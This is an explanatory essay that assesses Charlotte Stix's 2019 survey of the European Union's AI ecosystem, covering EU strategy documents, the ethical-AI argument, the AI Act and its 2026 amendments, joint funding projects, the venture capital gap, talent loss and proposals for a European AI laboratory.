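# Charlotte Stix's 2019 survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem

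## What is the survey, and how was it made?

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* is a report of about 40 pages on what the European Union (EU) was doing about artificial intelligence (AI) in early 2019. Charlotte Stix, a policy researcher, compiled it at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and published it in March 2019. She based it on a review of documents rather than a questionnaire. "Ecosystem" here means the policies, money, people, laboratories, companies and infrastructure that AI work in a region depends on.

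Commentators rarely counted the EU among the leading powers in AI. Stix wanted to know why, whether this reputation matched what the EU was doing, and what it would take for the EU to lead. She offered the survey as background for answering those questions.

### Who does what in the EU

In March 2019 the EU had 28 member states, including the United Kingdom. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws and runs EU funding programmes, but most of those laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and of ministers from the national governments. The member states run their own schools and universities, set most of their own taxes, fund research from their own budgets and write their own AI strategies. "What the EU is doing about AI" can therefore mean the work of the Commission, of the 28 governments, or of both. Stix mostly means the Commission's work, and includes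 national efforts where they connect to it.

EU measures also differ in legal force. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without further national measures, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. A directive sets a goal that each country must write into its own law. Declarations and plans create no legal duty, and the main joint AI documents of 2018 were of this kind. That year, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and in December the Commission published its Coordinated Plan to align the member states' AI strategies and spending. The Commission first proposed a binding law on AI, the AI Act, in 2021, two years after the survey.

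The Coordinated Plan was non-binding and carried no penalty for governments that were late in writing a national strategy. It set out to "encourage" every member state to write one by the end of 2019, according to the *AI Watch* report on those strategies from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Egmont Institute (2019), a Brussels think tank, counted at least eight member states that had already missed the deadline by the middle of that year, which implies an earlier deadline. Egmont dates France's adoption of a strategy to March 2018 and Germany's to November 2018. The survey's references to the Coordinated Plan are therefore evidence of what governments had agreed to try.

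The EU plans its spending in seven-year periods, and its large programmes run for a full period. Horizon 2020, the research and innovation programme worth about €80 billion, covered 2014 to 2020. The budget for the next period, 2021 to 2027, was still under negotiation in March 2019. Stix therefore had figures for a programme that was nearly over and for spending that the Commission had proposed but nobody had yet approved. Adding them together would give a total with no clear meaning. AI funding is still difficult to trace. *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a report by the think tank Open Future on how the EU funds AI, has one section on the challenges of analysing public investment data and another on the challenges of analysing private investment data.

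### The talk of a race

Much of the writing on AI policy at the time described a contest between the United States and China. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from CNAS, a Washington security think tank. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a later paper by Stix and Matthijs Maas, cites several works from 2018 on competition over AI, none of which mentions Europe in its title: Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*, a *Wired* article about an "AI Cold War", and a piece in *Foreign Affairs* on whether the Pentagon could win the AI arms race.

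Some specialists thought the picture was wrong. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many races among many countries, rather than the face-off between two that the media described. It argued that competition would be broad because AI is software and a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of the race story itself as well as of a real race, including the incentive for developers to cut corners. Both men later commented on Stix's draft.

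This disagreement affects what the survey could find. If AI is a race between the United States and China, the only question about the EU is how far behind it is. If AI is more like electricity, a region might lead in one part of it, such as its rules or its use in factories, without matching American or Chinese spending. Stix's project makes most sense on the second view. *A Survey of the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence ecosystem* (2019), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page for the survey, describes a aim consistent with that view, which is to investigate the assumption that the EU does not lead and to outline "existing building blocks" for leadership. She may have begun with a blunter question. Her CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, lists a forthcoming Cambridge report called "Why doesn't Europe lead on Artificial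 Intelligence?", which was probably the same project under a working title.

### The author and the January 2018 workshop

Stix came to the subject from philosophy. According to the same CV, she studied it at University College London, took a master's degree in philosophy and cognitive science at the London School of Economics, and edited a magazine. In 2016 and 2017 she worked on emerging technologies and future generations at the World Future Council. She then joined the Commission as a programme officer in its robotics and AI unit, where, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, she oversaw €18 million in projects and contributed to the EU-wide AI strategy. By 2018 she had moved to Cambridge as a research associate, and she also advised Element AI, a Canadian AI company, on European policy. (She later coordinated the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as the Gesellschaft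 für Informatik, Germany's computing society, records.)

As a former programme officer, Stix would have known which databases hold the funding decisions and which announcements had money behind them. But she was also describing a strategy she had helped to shape, and she was advising a company with an interest in European AI policy. These ties are a reason to read the survey's more hopeful passages with extra care, though they don't make any particular statement in it wrong.

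Stix's most direct preparation for the survey was a workshop in Brussels in January 2018, where the Commission and the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) brought together researchers, companies and officials to describe the state of AI in their countries. Stix drew up the report, which the Commission published on 18 April. Seventeen of the 28 EU member states took part, along with Israel, Norway and Switzerland. Poland, Hungary and Greece were among the 11 member states that did not, and of the countries that had joined the EU since 2004, only the Czech Republic, Estonia and Romania had a profile in the report. The European Commission's *The European Artificial Intelligence landscape* (2018), the web page that introduces the report, calls it "only a starting point". According to a disclaimer on the report, the national authorities had not reviewed it and it did not represent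 the Commission's views.

The 20 profiles vary because each rests on what a country's presenters chose to bring. The Belgian profile gives success rates for grant applications. The French-speaking community's research fund supported about 67 of 241 AI-related proposals between 2011 and 2017, at roughly €1.8 million a year, and its Flemish counterpart supported 175 of 832, at about €6.7 million a year. The Austrian profile counts 17 research institutes and 13 robotics companies. The Estonian one starts from the law on self-driving cars, which had led officials there to think about liability for AI in general. The material was too uneven to rank countries, and Stix did not try to do so in *The European AI Landscape*. A short overview names the United Kingdom, Germany and France as the strongest AI regions in the EU. It also gives a "top 10" of start-up cities that lists only nine, and an unsourced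 figure of €3.6 billion raised by European AI start-ups in 2017.

The more useful product of the workshop was a list of shared complaints. All the participating countries wanted a unified European approach. Most member states worried about academics and students leaving for the United States and China, and most countries saw limited access to open data as an obstacle. Government programmes and funding differed widely between countries, and most investment overall seemed to come from industry and private funds. In a closing discussion, held under a rule that no speaker may be identified, participants warned that the whole European system could weaken if it did not overcome fragmentation, meaning that research, money and rules were spread over many countries without enough connection between them. They also said that setting up a company takes a couple of days in Silicon Valley but could take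 up to six months in France. The report ends with ten proposed next steps, including a European research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a continent-wide data infrastructure, and more research money for questions such as safety.

Stix organised the 2019 survey by theme instead of by country, looked at the EU level first, and relied on published documents, whereas the workshop had relied on presentations. The survey also had much more to cover, since the Commission's AI strategy, the High-Level Expert Group and the Coordinated Plan all date from after the workshop. Fragmentation and the loss of talent are prominent in both the survey and the workshop report. Stix wrote both, so the survey should not count as a second, independent discovery of those problems, but it could document them with published sources.

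### How Stix made the survey, and what the method can show

Stix worked mainly from EU legislation, policy and strategy papers, public databases of ongoing projects, and funding decisions. She reports no interviews. The survey has 241 notes, about six to a page. Seven colleagues commented on the draft. In a note, she discloses that the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), a group promoting high-risk research, also commented on the paragraph describing it. She does not rank the member states or compare the EU systematically with the United States or China.

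Reading official documents is a good way to establish what exists. A funding decision records who will receive how much, for what work and until when, and a strategy paper records what an institution promised and on what date. Anyone can check these details by following the citations. A reliable list was useful to people new to EU policy in 2019, who faced dozens of overlapping programmes and networks.

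Grant records and training budgets do not show whether the programmes worked, such as whether grant partners built anything that others used or whether graduates stayed in Europe. Most of the documents also come from the bodies that run the programmes, which describe their own work favourably. Even a complete description of the EU cannot settle the question about its reputation, because whether the EU is behind depends on how it compares with others.

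Other researchers used methods that produced kinds of evidence missing from Stix's survey. The consultancy Roland Berger and the start-up association France Digitale built a database of European start-ups, laboratories and communities, partly through a web survey. Drawing on that database, Roland Berger's *Joining the dots* reported 2,261 start-ups and 383 laboratories and sorted 30 countries into dominant ones, rising stars and followers. The Joint Research Centre put the national strategies into a common framework so that governments could compare them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later reviewed progress on the Coordinated Plan with a questionnaire and interviews, which comes closer to showing whether a programme had any effect. Each of these methods has its own weaknesses. For example, a count of start-ups doesn't measure their quality.

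Stix also left out Brexit, and said so in one of the first notes. This is understandable, since the United Kingdom was due to leave at the end of that same month and the terms were still in dispute. It eventually left in January 2020. But the omission limits the survey's use today. The workshop had placed the United Kingdom among the three strongest AI regions in the EU, and Egmont expected the Union to lose one of its most important players in AI research. The British government had put together a package of almost £1 billion for AI in 2018. Any strength in the survey that rests on British universities or companies no longer applies to today's EU of 27.

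Stix called the survey a "living document", which suggests that she meant to revise it, but no revised version seems to have appeared. The copy she posted on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, on 28 December 2020 is still dated March 2019, and the Leverhulme Centre offers a single version, labelled 2019. Stix still cited the 2019 survey in 2021, when she discussed the threat of fragmentation in *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on institutions for governing AI. She seems to have continued the updating in the European AI Newsletter, which she compiled. The survey is best read as a description of the ecosystem in March 2019, and its figures should not be taken as figures for 2020, the year it was posted on arXiv.

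The first part of the survey describes the EU's AI strategy, its plans and the bodies behind them. The second covers the funding, training, research networks and shared infrastructure available to support that policy. Stix's main conclusions are that the EU could become a distinctive leader in ethical AI, and that it must first find more money, keep more of its skilled people and connect its scattered research. By "ethical AI" she means the EU's stated aim of AI that is human-centred, trustworthy and respectful of fundamental rights.

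## What did the survey count as the EU's strengths?

Stix found that EU leadership in AI could build on a shared 2018 strategy centred on ethical AI and on joint projects in which the Commission, national governments, companies and universities were already pooling money or equipment. Little of the strategy had been put into practice by March 2019, so its value as a strength depends on what each of its documents committed anyone to do.

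### The 2018 strategy

On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed the Declaration of Cooperation. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania signed later. The European Commission's announcement, *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), described "a strong will to join forces". The Declaration itself, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), contains no sums of money. Governments agreed to "consider" giving AI priority in research funding, to "exchange views" on research agendas, ethics and jobs, and to assess progress regularly. The wording is firmest on ethics, where they agreed to "ensure" that humans remain at the centre of AI and to "prevent" its harmful creation and use. Stix notes that it is unclear what counts as harm. She still took the Declaration as a serious sign of intent, which seems fair for a text that all 28 member states eventually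 signed, but it is weak evidence that any of them would spend or legislate differently.

Two weeks later the Commission published its own strategy as a "communication", a policy paper without legal force. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) has three aims:

- to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and get more companies and public bodies using AI;
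- to prepare people for changes in work and education;
- to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework.

The definite promises in this paper mostly concern the Commission's own work. The Commission said it would set up the AI Alliance by July 2018, have draft ethics guidelines ready by the end of that year, and publish guidance on product liability law by mid-2019. It also promised more research money from Horizon 2020. The headline target of €20 billion in investment depended mainly on governments and companies.

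In its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* of 7 December 2018, the European Commission encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019, or to add AI to another strategy. (The Joint Research Centre's report gives the deadline as the end of 2019.) Each country could decide the form and contents. Officials from the member states would meet at least twice a year, and they and the Commission would choose common benchmarks in 2019 and check progress annually. When the plan came out, only France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany had a dedicated strategy. Stix suggested that this could be the first time a set of countries had tried light-touch coordination of AI governance.

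Two advisory bodies supported this work. The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 after an open call, with 23 members from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Half the group drafted ethics guidelines and the other half drafted policy and investment recommendations, and the Commission was free to reject both. The European AI Alliance was an online forum that anyone could join without obligation, and its members could comment on the experts' drafts. Stix admired the attempt at a Europe-wide conversation but worried that having so many members might make the forum hard to manage and less influential.

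Stix reports the make-up of the expert group without comment, but others objected to it. According to *Europe and AI*, a 2020 paper by Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, some of the group's members argued that business interests had captured its agenda.

### The argument about ethical AI

Stix's main argument about the EU's prospects starts from the wording of these documents. Again and again they describe AI that keeps humans at the centre and respects fundamental rights. Two other advisory bodies had used similar language:

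- In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents civil society in the EU, called for a "human-in-command" approach, a code of ethics and a system of standards for checking AI. It also backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
- In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, called for an overarching framework for AI. It warned of "ethics shopping", in which companies move to countries with lower standards, and suggested new rights, including one to meaningful human contact.

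The expert group's draft guidelines of December 2018 defined trustworthy AI as AI that has an ethical purpose and is technically robust. They also connected ethics to commerce by presenting ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI".

Stix then looks for actions that match the EU's words. Her main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, have it erased and move it elsewhere, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million. She also cites an ePrivacy regulation for online communication, which she expected soon. It never passed, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Her other examples are two small projects. DECODE, which had 14 partners and nearly €5 million from the Commission, was testing a digital wallet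 that let people in Barcelona and Amsterdam decide who used their data and for what. Algo Awareness, still at an early stage, was to study how automated decisions affect citizens and design policy responses.

Stix concludes from the EU's words and actions that it sees itself as a leader in ethical AI. She adds that this ambition "may contribute to a unique competitive advantage" if the EU acts on it quickly and appropriately.

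The conclusion about how the EU sees itself is well supported, though the sources are less independent than their number suggests. The Commission appointed the expert group, takes advice from the ethics group, and based the Coordinated Plan on its own Communication, so similarities between these texts are to be expected.

The claim that higher standards give the EU a competitive advantage is a prediction about markets, so it needs another kind of evidence. Stix's only reference for it is a page on the website of Finland's economy ministry. The European Commission had already asserted in April 2018 that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge", so on this point the survey largely repeats a claim by the institution it describes. Brattberg and colleagues explain that consumers would eventually prefer European products to American or Chinese ones because of the higher standards.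 The survey has no data to test this, either on whether customers pay more for AI that meets those standards or on whether European companies can meet them more cheaply than foreign ones.

The GDPR may not give European companies an advantage, because it also covers companies outside the EU that handle the data of people inside it. An American company that complies can offer its European customers the same protection as a European rival. Some commentators also thought the GDPR would slow AI innovation in Europe, which would make it a disadvantage. Stix mentions this worry in a note but does not weigh it against her conclusion.

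The argument is more convincing if it claims only that the EU might lead by writing standards that other countries adopt, whether or not European companies sell more as a result. Stix points to the EU's record on vehicle emissions and product certification. She confuses the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, with a company called Certification Europe, but the precedent is real. Brattberg and colleagues make a similar case using the "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to set global norms through the size of its market and the reach of its rules. Setting standards would be a kind of leadership, but it would not by itself give Europe an AI industry.

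### From guidelines to law

Brattberg and colleagues wrote in July 2020 that it was not yet clear whether the EU's human-centred concepts would be useful or "merely empty slogans". They also argued that regulation could not be Europe's main strategy. They said Europe still had to protect its research base, help start-ups grow and finish its single digital market. Too many rules, they warned, could leave European companies with less data and make them slower to adopt AI.

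Stix had partly answered this objection in advance. She wrote that the EU would have to expand, clarify and implement its focus on ethical AI, and make it part of a broader strategy. That strategy would probably need continued support for cutting-edge research, successful commercial uses of AI, and national plans that fit together. Her answer is sensible, but she concedes most of the objection. The EU was short of commercial success and coordination, so even on her account ethics could improve a strong position in AI but couldn't replace one. Brattberg and colleagues also called the EU's social and ethical emphasis "a major asset", so the two sides are closer than the line about slogans suggests.

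The charge of empty slogans has held up less well than the point about strategy. The expert group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, weeks after the survey. They added lawfulness to the definition of trustworthy AI and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. More than 450 stakeholders registered to try out the accompanying checklist, and according to Brattberg and colleagues, users complained that some requirements were vague and others redundant. The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act is binding law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Act bans some practices and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit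 scoring.

Governments and companies had lobbied successfully to loosen the Act before it passed. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes an exemption for national security and a retreat from the European Parliament's attempt to ban most remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A group of member states led by France pushed for these changes. These governments had promised in 2018 to keep humans at the centre of AI.

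By 2025 the EU had turned towards deregulation. The Commission shelved a planned directive on liability for harm from AI. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report that inconsistent and restrictive rules were holding back the EU's economy. The American vice-president, JD Vance, also urged Europe to ease its regulation of technology. Csernatoni thinks that Europe's divided digital market, its shortage of venture capital and its dependence on American cloud companies do far more damage than its rules. She also thinks that if the EU weakened its rules, it would lose its credibility without fixing any of these problems.

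Csernatoni also accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters entrepreneurs and investors. This complicates the argument about competitive advantage, which assumes that the same reputation attracts customers. Csernatoni cites Draghi's finding that 73% of foundation models (large AI models that developers adapt to many uses) since 2017 had come from the United States and 15% from China. These figures suggest that by 2024 ethical AI had not given Europe a visible lead in building models, though they don't show that ethics held Europe back, since money and computing power could explain them.

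The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act itself in November 2025, in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). (An "omnibus" is a single law that amends several others.) The final version, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bears the date 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its main effect is to postpone the duties for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
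|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

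The omnibus also tightens the law in one respect. It bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban starts on 2 December 2026. The omnibus also simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The Act's transparency duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU has therefore delayed but not abandoned the most demanding part of its law. Because of the delay, nobody can yet measure whether complying with the high-risk rules helps European companies sell AI. That evidence will not exist before about 2028, almost a decade after Stix suggested this advantage.

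### The joint projects

Stix's other strength depends less on forecasts, because the projects already existed and most had budgets. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* gives these figures for the five main ones:

| Project | Purpose | Money | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Robotics research and innovation | €700 million from the Commission, €2.1 billion from industry | About 250 members |
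| ECSEL | Electronic components and systems | €1.4 billion public, €1.2 billion from industry | 30 countries and three industry associations |
| EuroHPC | Supercomputers | About €1 billion, including €486 million from the EU | 25 countries |
| AI4EU | A shared online platform for AI tools and expertise | €20 million until 2021 | 79 partners in 21 countries |
| Digital Innovation Hubs | Local advice and testing for businesses | €500 million over five years | About 450 hubs |

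Most of this money was for things that AI needs or works with, such as chips and robots. AI4EU, the only project in the table devoted to AI itself, had a budget less than 1% the size of SPARC's. The French company Thales led AI4EU, which planned eight pilots in fields such as healthcare and agriculture, as well as an observatory to monitor respect for human-centred values.

At least one of the figures is uncertain. The European Commission puts public and private investment in ECSEL at €4.8 billion by 2020, nearly twice Stix's total of €2.6 billion.

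Robotics was the field where Europe could most plausibly claim to lead already. Stix reports that Europe had about 32% of the world market for industrial robots, and the Commission describes three of the largest manufacturers, KUKA, ABB and Comau, as European. But not all of this industry was owned or governed within the EU. The Chinese company Midea had bought KUKA, as Stix notes elsewhere, and ABB has its headquarters in Switzerland.

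The hubs had the more modest purpose of helping companies use AI. In the European Commission's example, a small company that makes metal parts for cars asks its regional hub how AI could improve production. Experts from the hub visit the factory, consult other hubs, propose a solution and put it in place, with the EU paying part of the cost. This help could matter a great deal because, by the Commission's count, only one in five small and medium-sized companies was highly digitised. However, the existing hubs worked mainly on robotics, and the Commission was still looking for 30 that would specialise in AI. The number of hubs also doesn't show how many companies they helped.

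The EuroHPC supercomputing partnership had the clearest and most easily checked target. European researchers often had to process their data outside Europe because the EU lacked supercomputers. EuroHPC aimed to have machines just below exascale by 2020 and exascale machines around 2022 or 2023. An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations per second. According to the conditions Stix quotes, the exascale machines should also use competitive EU technology and rank among the top three in the world.

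EuroHPC reached exascale about two years late, in November 2025, with JUPITER, its machine at Jülich in Germany. JUPITER ranked fourth in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. It gives European researchers the machine they needed, but most of its computing power comes from chips from the American company Nvidia, so Europe still depends on foreign technology to build such a machine.

Stix looked outside AI for larger examples and chose CERN and the Human Brain Project. CERN had 22 member countries, about 2,600 staff and a yearly budget of about 1.15 billion Swiss francs. The Human Brain Project was a ten-year EU research programme that began in 2013. It had a budget of €89 million for the two years to March 2018 and paid for about 444 full-time posts at 116 universities and research centres.

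CERN is a weaker precedent for the EU than the Human Brain Project, although it is more famous. Stix writes that CERN receives significant EU funding, but her fact box lists the Commission only as an observer. CERN's member countries run and fund it, and they include Switzerland, Norway and Israel, which are outside the EU. CERN shows that European governments can share one large laboratory for decades, but not that the EU can organise one. The Human Brain Project was the EU's own, and it spread its money over more than a hundred institutions. Researchers who wanted a European laboratory for AI could therefore choose between a single site and a project distributed across the continent.

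## What did it find about money, talent and scattered research?

Stix thought the EU had too little private investment and was losing too many skilled people, and her second main conclusion is about these problems. She gives figures for investment, though several need correcting. Her evidence on talent and scattered research comes mostly from newspaper articles, government plans and open letters from researchers who wanted funding.

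### The venture capital gap

Venture capital is private investment in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* reports that venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States in 2016. Stix does not calculate investment per person, but the populations given in a note, about 512 million and 323 million, put it at about €13 in the EU and €122 in the United States. The gap is about sixfold in total and nearly tenfold per person. The per-person comparison is more informative because a larger population should produce more companies worth backing.

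These sums cover venture capital of every kind, not just AI, and they vary by source. Tech.eu's *Say hello to VentureEU, a €2.1 billion funds-of-funds programme* (2018) puts investment in 2016 at more than €16 billion, although that total includes Turkey, Russia and Israel. In 2019 the European Investment Bank put annual venture financing at €21 billion in Europe and €90 billion in the United States, a ratio of just over four to one. Stix was right that the United States was far ahead, but the sixfold gap is a rough estimate.

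European venture funds were also small. *What we do*, a web page of the European Investment Fund (EIF), which puts public money into venture funds, gives their average size as €56 million in Europe and €156 million in the United States. A €56 million fund would have to stake more than half its money to put €30 million into one growing company. Companies that need such sums therefore look to larger American funds, and some of these companies move. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, cite Draghi's finding that 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth over $1 billion, relocated abroad between 2008 and 2021.

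The overall gap has hardly changed. *Europe's venture capital gap and the financing of high-growth firms* (Baumann, Gati and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the European Central Bank, puts the total size of venture funds at about €930 billion in the United States and €150 billion in the EU. The ratio is again about six to one, though it compares the size of the funds rather than one year's investment.

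The gap is wider in AI. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI received 34% of the €1.33 trillion in American venture capital between 2020 and 2025, or about €452 billion. In Europe it received 18% of €252 billion, or about €45 billion, a tenth of the American total. AI's share of European venture capital had risen to 27% by 2025.

The funding shortage is worst when companies need more money than their first investors can provide. The European Commission found that EU investors supply most of the money in AI funding rounds below €10 million, but only 26% in deals above €25 million. One reason is that American pension funds and foundations invest more in venture capital. EU pension assets were worth about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States.

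Baumann and colleagues have some evidence that Europe turns away companies that would find backers in the United States, so a shortage of companies worth funding may not explain why it attracts less money. Among companies that had tried and failed to raise venture capital, they found that the typical European one had nearly twice as many employees as the American one and was growing about 15 percentage points faster. The two were similar in age and patents. A comparison of failed deals cannot show how many such companies Europe turns away.

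### Public funds and the €20 billion target

Stix describes several public programmes meant to help close the gap. Their headline figures combine money the EU had set aside with investment it hoped to attract.

| Programme | Public money | Investment hoped for | Only for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020, AI part, 2018–2020 | €1.5 billion | €2.5 billion more from partnerships with industry | Yes |
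| Digital Europe, AI part, 2021–2027 | €2.5 billion, proposed | No figure | Yes |
| VentureEU | €410 million | €2.1 billion | No |
| European Fund for Strategic Investment | €33.5 billion | €500 billion by 2020 | No |
| European Innovation Council pilot, 2018–2020 | €2.7 billion | No figure | No |

Through VentureEU, the EU puts money into six large funds. These raise more from private investors and then invest in smaller funds, which buy shares in companies. The European Investment Fund expected about 1,500 companies to benefit.

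Some of the figures in the survey are wrong or doubtful:

- In the main text, Horizon 2020 provides €1.5 billion for AI, and a further €2.5 billion is expected from partnerships. The summary box gives €2.5 billion as the AI funding itself. The text is almost certainly right, because Stix repeats the €1.5 billion elsewhere.
- The box on the strategic investment fund lists €225.3 billion as "Investment in 2017", while the text says that the fund "reached" this total in 2017. A running total since the fund began in 2015 is more plausible, since the goal for the whole period to 2020 was €500 billion.
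- Stix describes VentureEU as a programme for AI. The EIF lists digital technology in general, life sciences, medical technology and energy efficiency.
- She also calls the €2.1 billion "additional" to the EU's €410 million. The EIF's wording suggests that it includes the €410 million.

All four make the EU's effort look larger than it was. Anyone who copied the boxes without reading the text would overstate Horizon 2020's AI funding by two-thirds.

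The largest number in the survey is the target of €20 billion of investment in AI by the end of 2020, with a similar sum every year after that. The Commission controlled only €1.5 billion of the first €20 billion, or 7.5%. It expected another €2.5 billion from the partnerships, which left about €16 billion for governments and companies to find. If the first €20 billion covered the three years from 2018, the target was less than €7 billion a year until the end of 2020 and about three times as much afterwards. Stix calls the figure "speculative and non-committal", but in a note that a reader could easily miss.

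The EU still announces such targets. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. Open Future traces €150 billion of that to a pledge by investors and companies, and warns that published figures often mix actual spending with promises. According to Negele and colleagues, InvestAI includes €7 billion in new public funding, or 3.5% of the total.

### Keeping, attracting and training people

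Stix divides the talent problem into keeping skilled people in the EU, attracting others, and training enough people to meet demand. She doesn't estimate how many researchers were leaving. Her references are mostly press reports, but they also include the Commission's page for the workshop report she drew up.

She also uses "brain drain" broadly, to include researchers who stay in Europe but work for foreign-owned companies. Her examples of companies bought by foreign firms include DeepMind (by Google), SwiftKey (Microsoft), VocalIQ (Apple) and KUKA (Midea). There is a case for counting these researchers, because the foreign owner decides what they work on and takes the profits. But a researcher at DeepMind in London still lives in Europe, may train others there, and might have moved to California if Google had not funded work in London. Losing ownership of a company is a different problem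 from losing its staff, and higher university salaries would address only the loss of staff. Most of Stix's examples were also British, so they are weak evidence about today's EU.

The survey's most direct remedies come from national plans. The French plan suggested doubling the salaries of early-career researchers, cutting their paperwork and encouraging work across disciplines. The British plan proposed doubling the number of visas for exceptional talent and making it easier for holders to settle. The Finnish plan discussed what would persuade a whole family to move, such as international schools, day care and jobs for spouses.

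The EU's own programmes focused mostly on training. The Digital Skills and Jobs Coalition aimed to prepare one million unemployed young people for digital jobs by 2020. The European Social Fund offered €2.3 billion for digital skills, and a traineeship scheme had places for 6,000 students and recent graduates. These programmes could help fill the roughly 350,000 digital vacancies that Stix mentions, but they would do little to keep a professor of machine learning in Europe. Stix concludes that the EU "appears to pay less attention to talent retainment and attraction".

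That seems right, with two qualifications Stix does not make. Member states run most universities, so the Commission could not have doubled French salaries. EU research grants also pay for research posts, which helps keep researchers, but she counts those grants under funding.

Later evidence supports her. Negele and colleagues find that the EU trains AI talent well but struggles to retain it. In 2022, only about 8% of top AI researchers, judged by papers at highly selective conferences, worked in continental Europe. Another 8% worked in the United Kingdom and 12% in China, while most worked in the United States. The EU has more people with basic AI skills than jobs for them, but fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy. General digital training, the EU's main response in 2019, does not fill these advanced vacancies.

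Europe also attracts AI workers. About 28% of Ireland's AI workforce and 13% of Germany's took their first degree in India, and some EU countries now gain more AI workers than they lose. In a 2025 *Nature* poll, 75% of the American scientists who responded were considering a move abroad. That could help Europe, but people who are thinking of leaving are more likely to answer such a poll, and many of them will stay.

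Stix takes examples from the national plans but does not compare the plans systematically. She uses four of the five dedicated strategies that existed by December 2018, leaving out Sweden's. For Germany she cites an outline from July 2018, although Germany had published its full strategy four months before the survey came out. She also doesn't say which proposals the governments had funded. Her account shows that governments had ideas the Commission lacked, but it doesn't show which country was doing most to keep its researchers.

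### Scattered research and the laboratory proposals

The survey's warning about fragmented research comes largely from a 2018 open letter in which prominent researchers called for a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). They argued that Europe had strong research centres, but that having them spread across the member states might cause harmful fragmentation in the long run. Stix repeats this argument but doesn't measure the fragmentation, for example by counting how often researchers in different EU countries published together or by comparing the size of European and American research groups. The letter's backers were well placed to know about the problem, but they were also asking for money to solve it.

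Stix compares three proposals for a European laboratory and then describes two smaller initiatives, the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI) and the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (PRAIRIE):

| Proposal | Who was behind it | Design | Status in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (2017) | Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist | One large, well-funded international organisation | Unclear |
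| ELLIS (2018) | Leading machine learning researchers | A lab across several countries, with a European PhD programme | Professional association announced |
| CLAIRE (2018) | More than 1,900 supporters | A confederation of laboratories covering all of AI | First symposium held |
| JEDI (2018) | A French and German group | An agency to fund high-risk research | Choosing its experts; about €235 million expected |
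| PRAIRIE (2018) | French institutes and companies, with President Macron's support | A Paris institute linked to foreign centres | Starting up; budget unclear |

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, differed mainly in scope from ELLIS, which concentrated on machine learning. CLAIRE aimed to include every branch of AI and put more weight on trustworthy systems. Both would have connected researchers without moving them, and their supporters agreed to press together for shared computing power "at Google scale". A CERN for AI would instead have brought many researchers into one organisation. Stix attributes this idea to "a single advocate", Marcus, but her own report on the January 2018 workshop had listed a European centre modelled on CERN among its proposed next steps.

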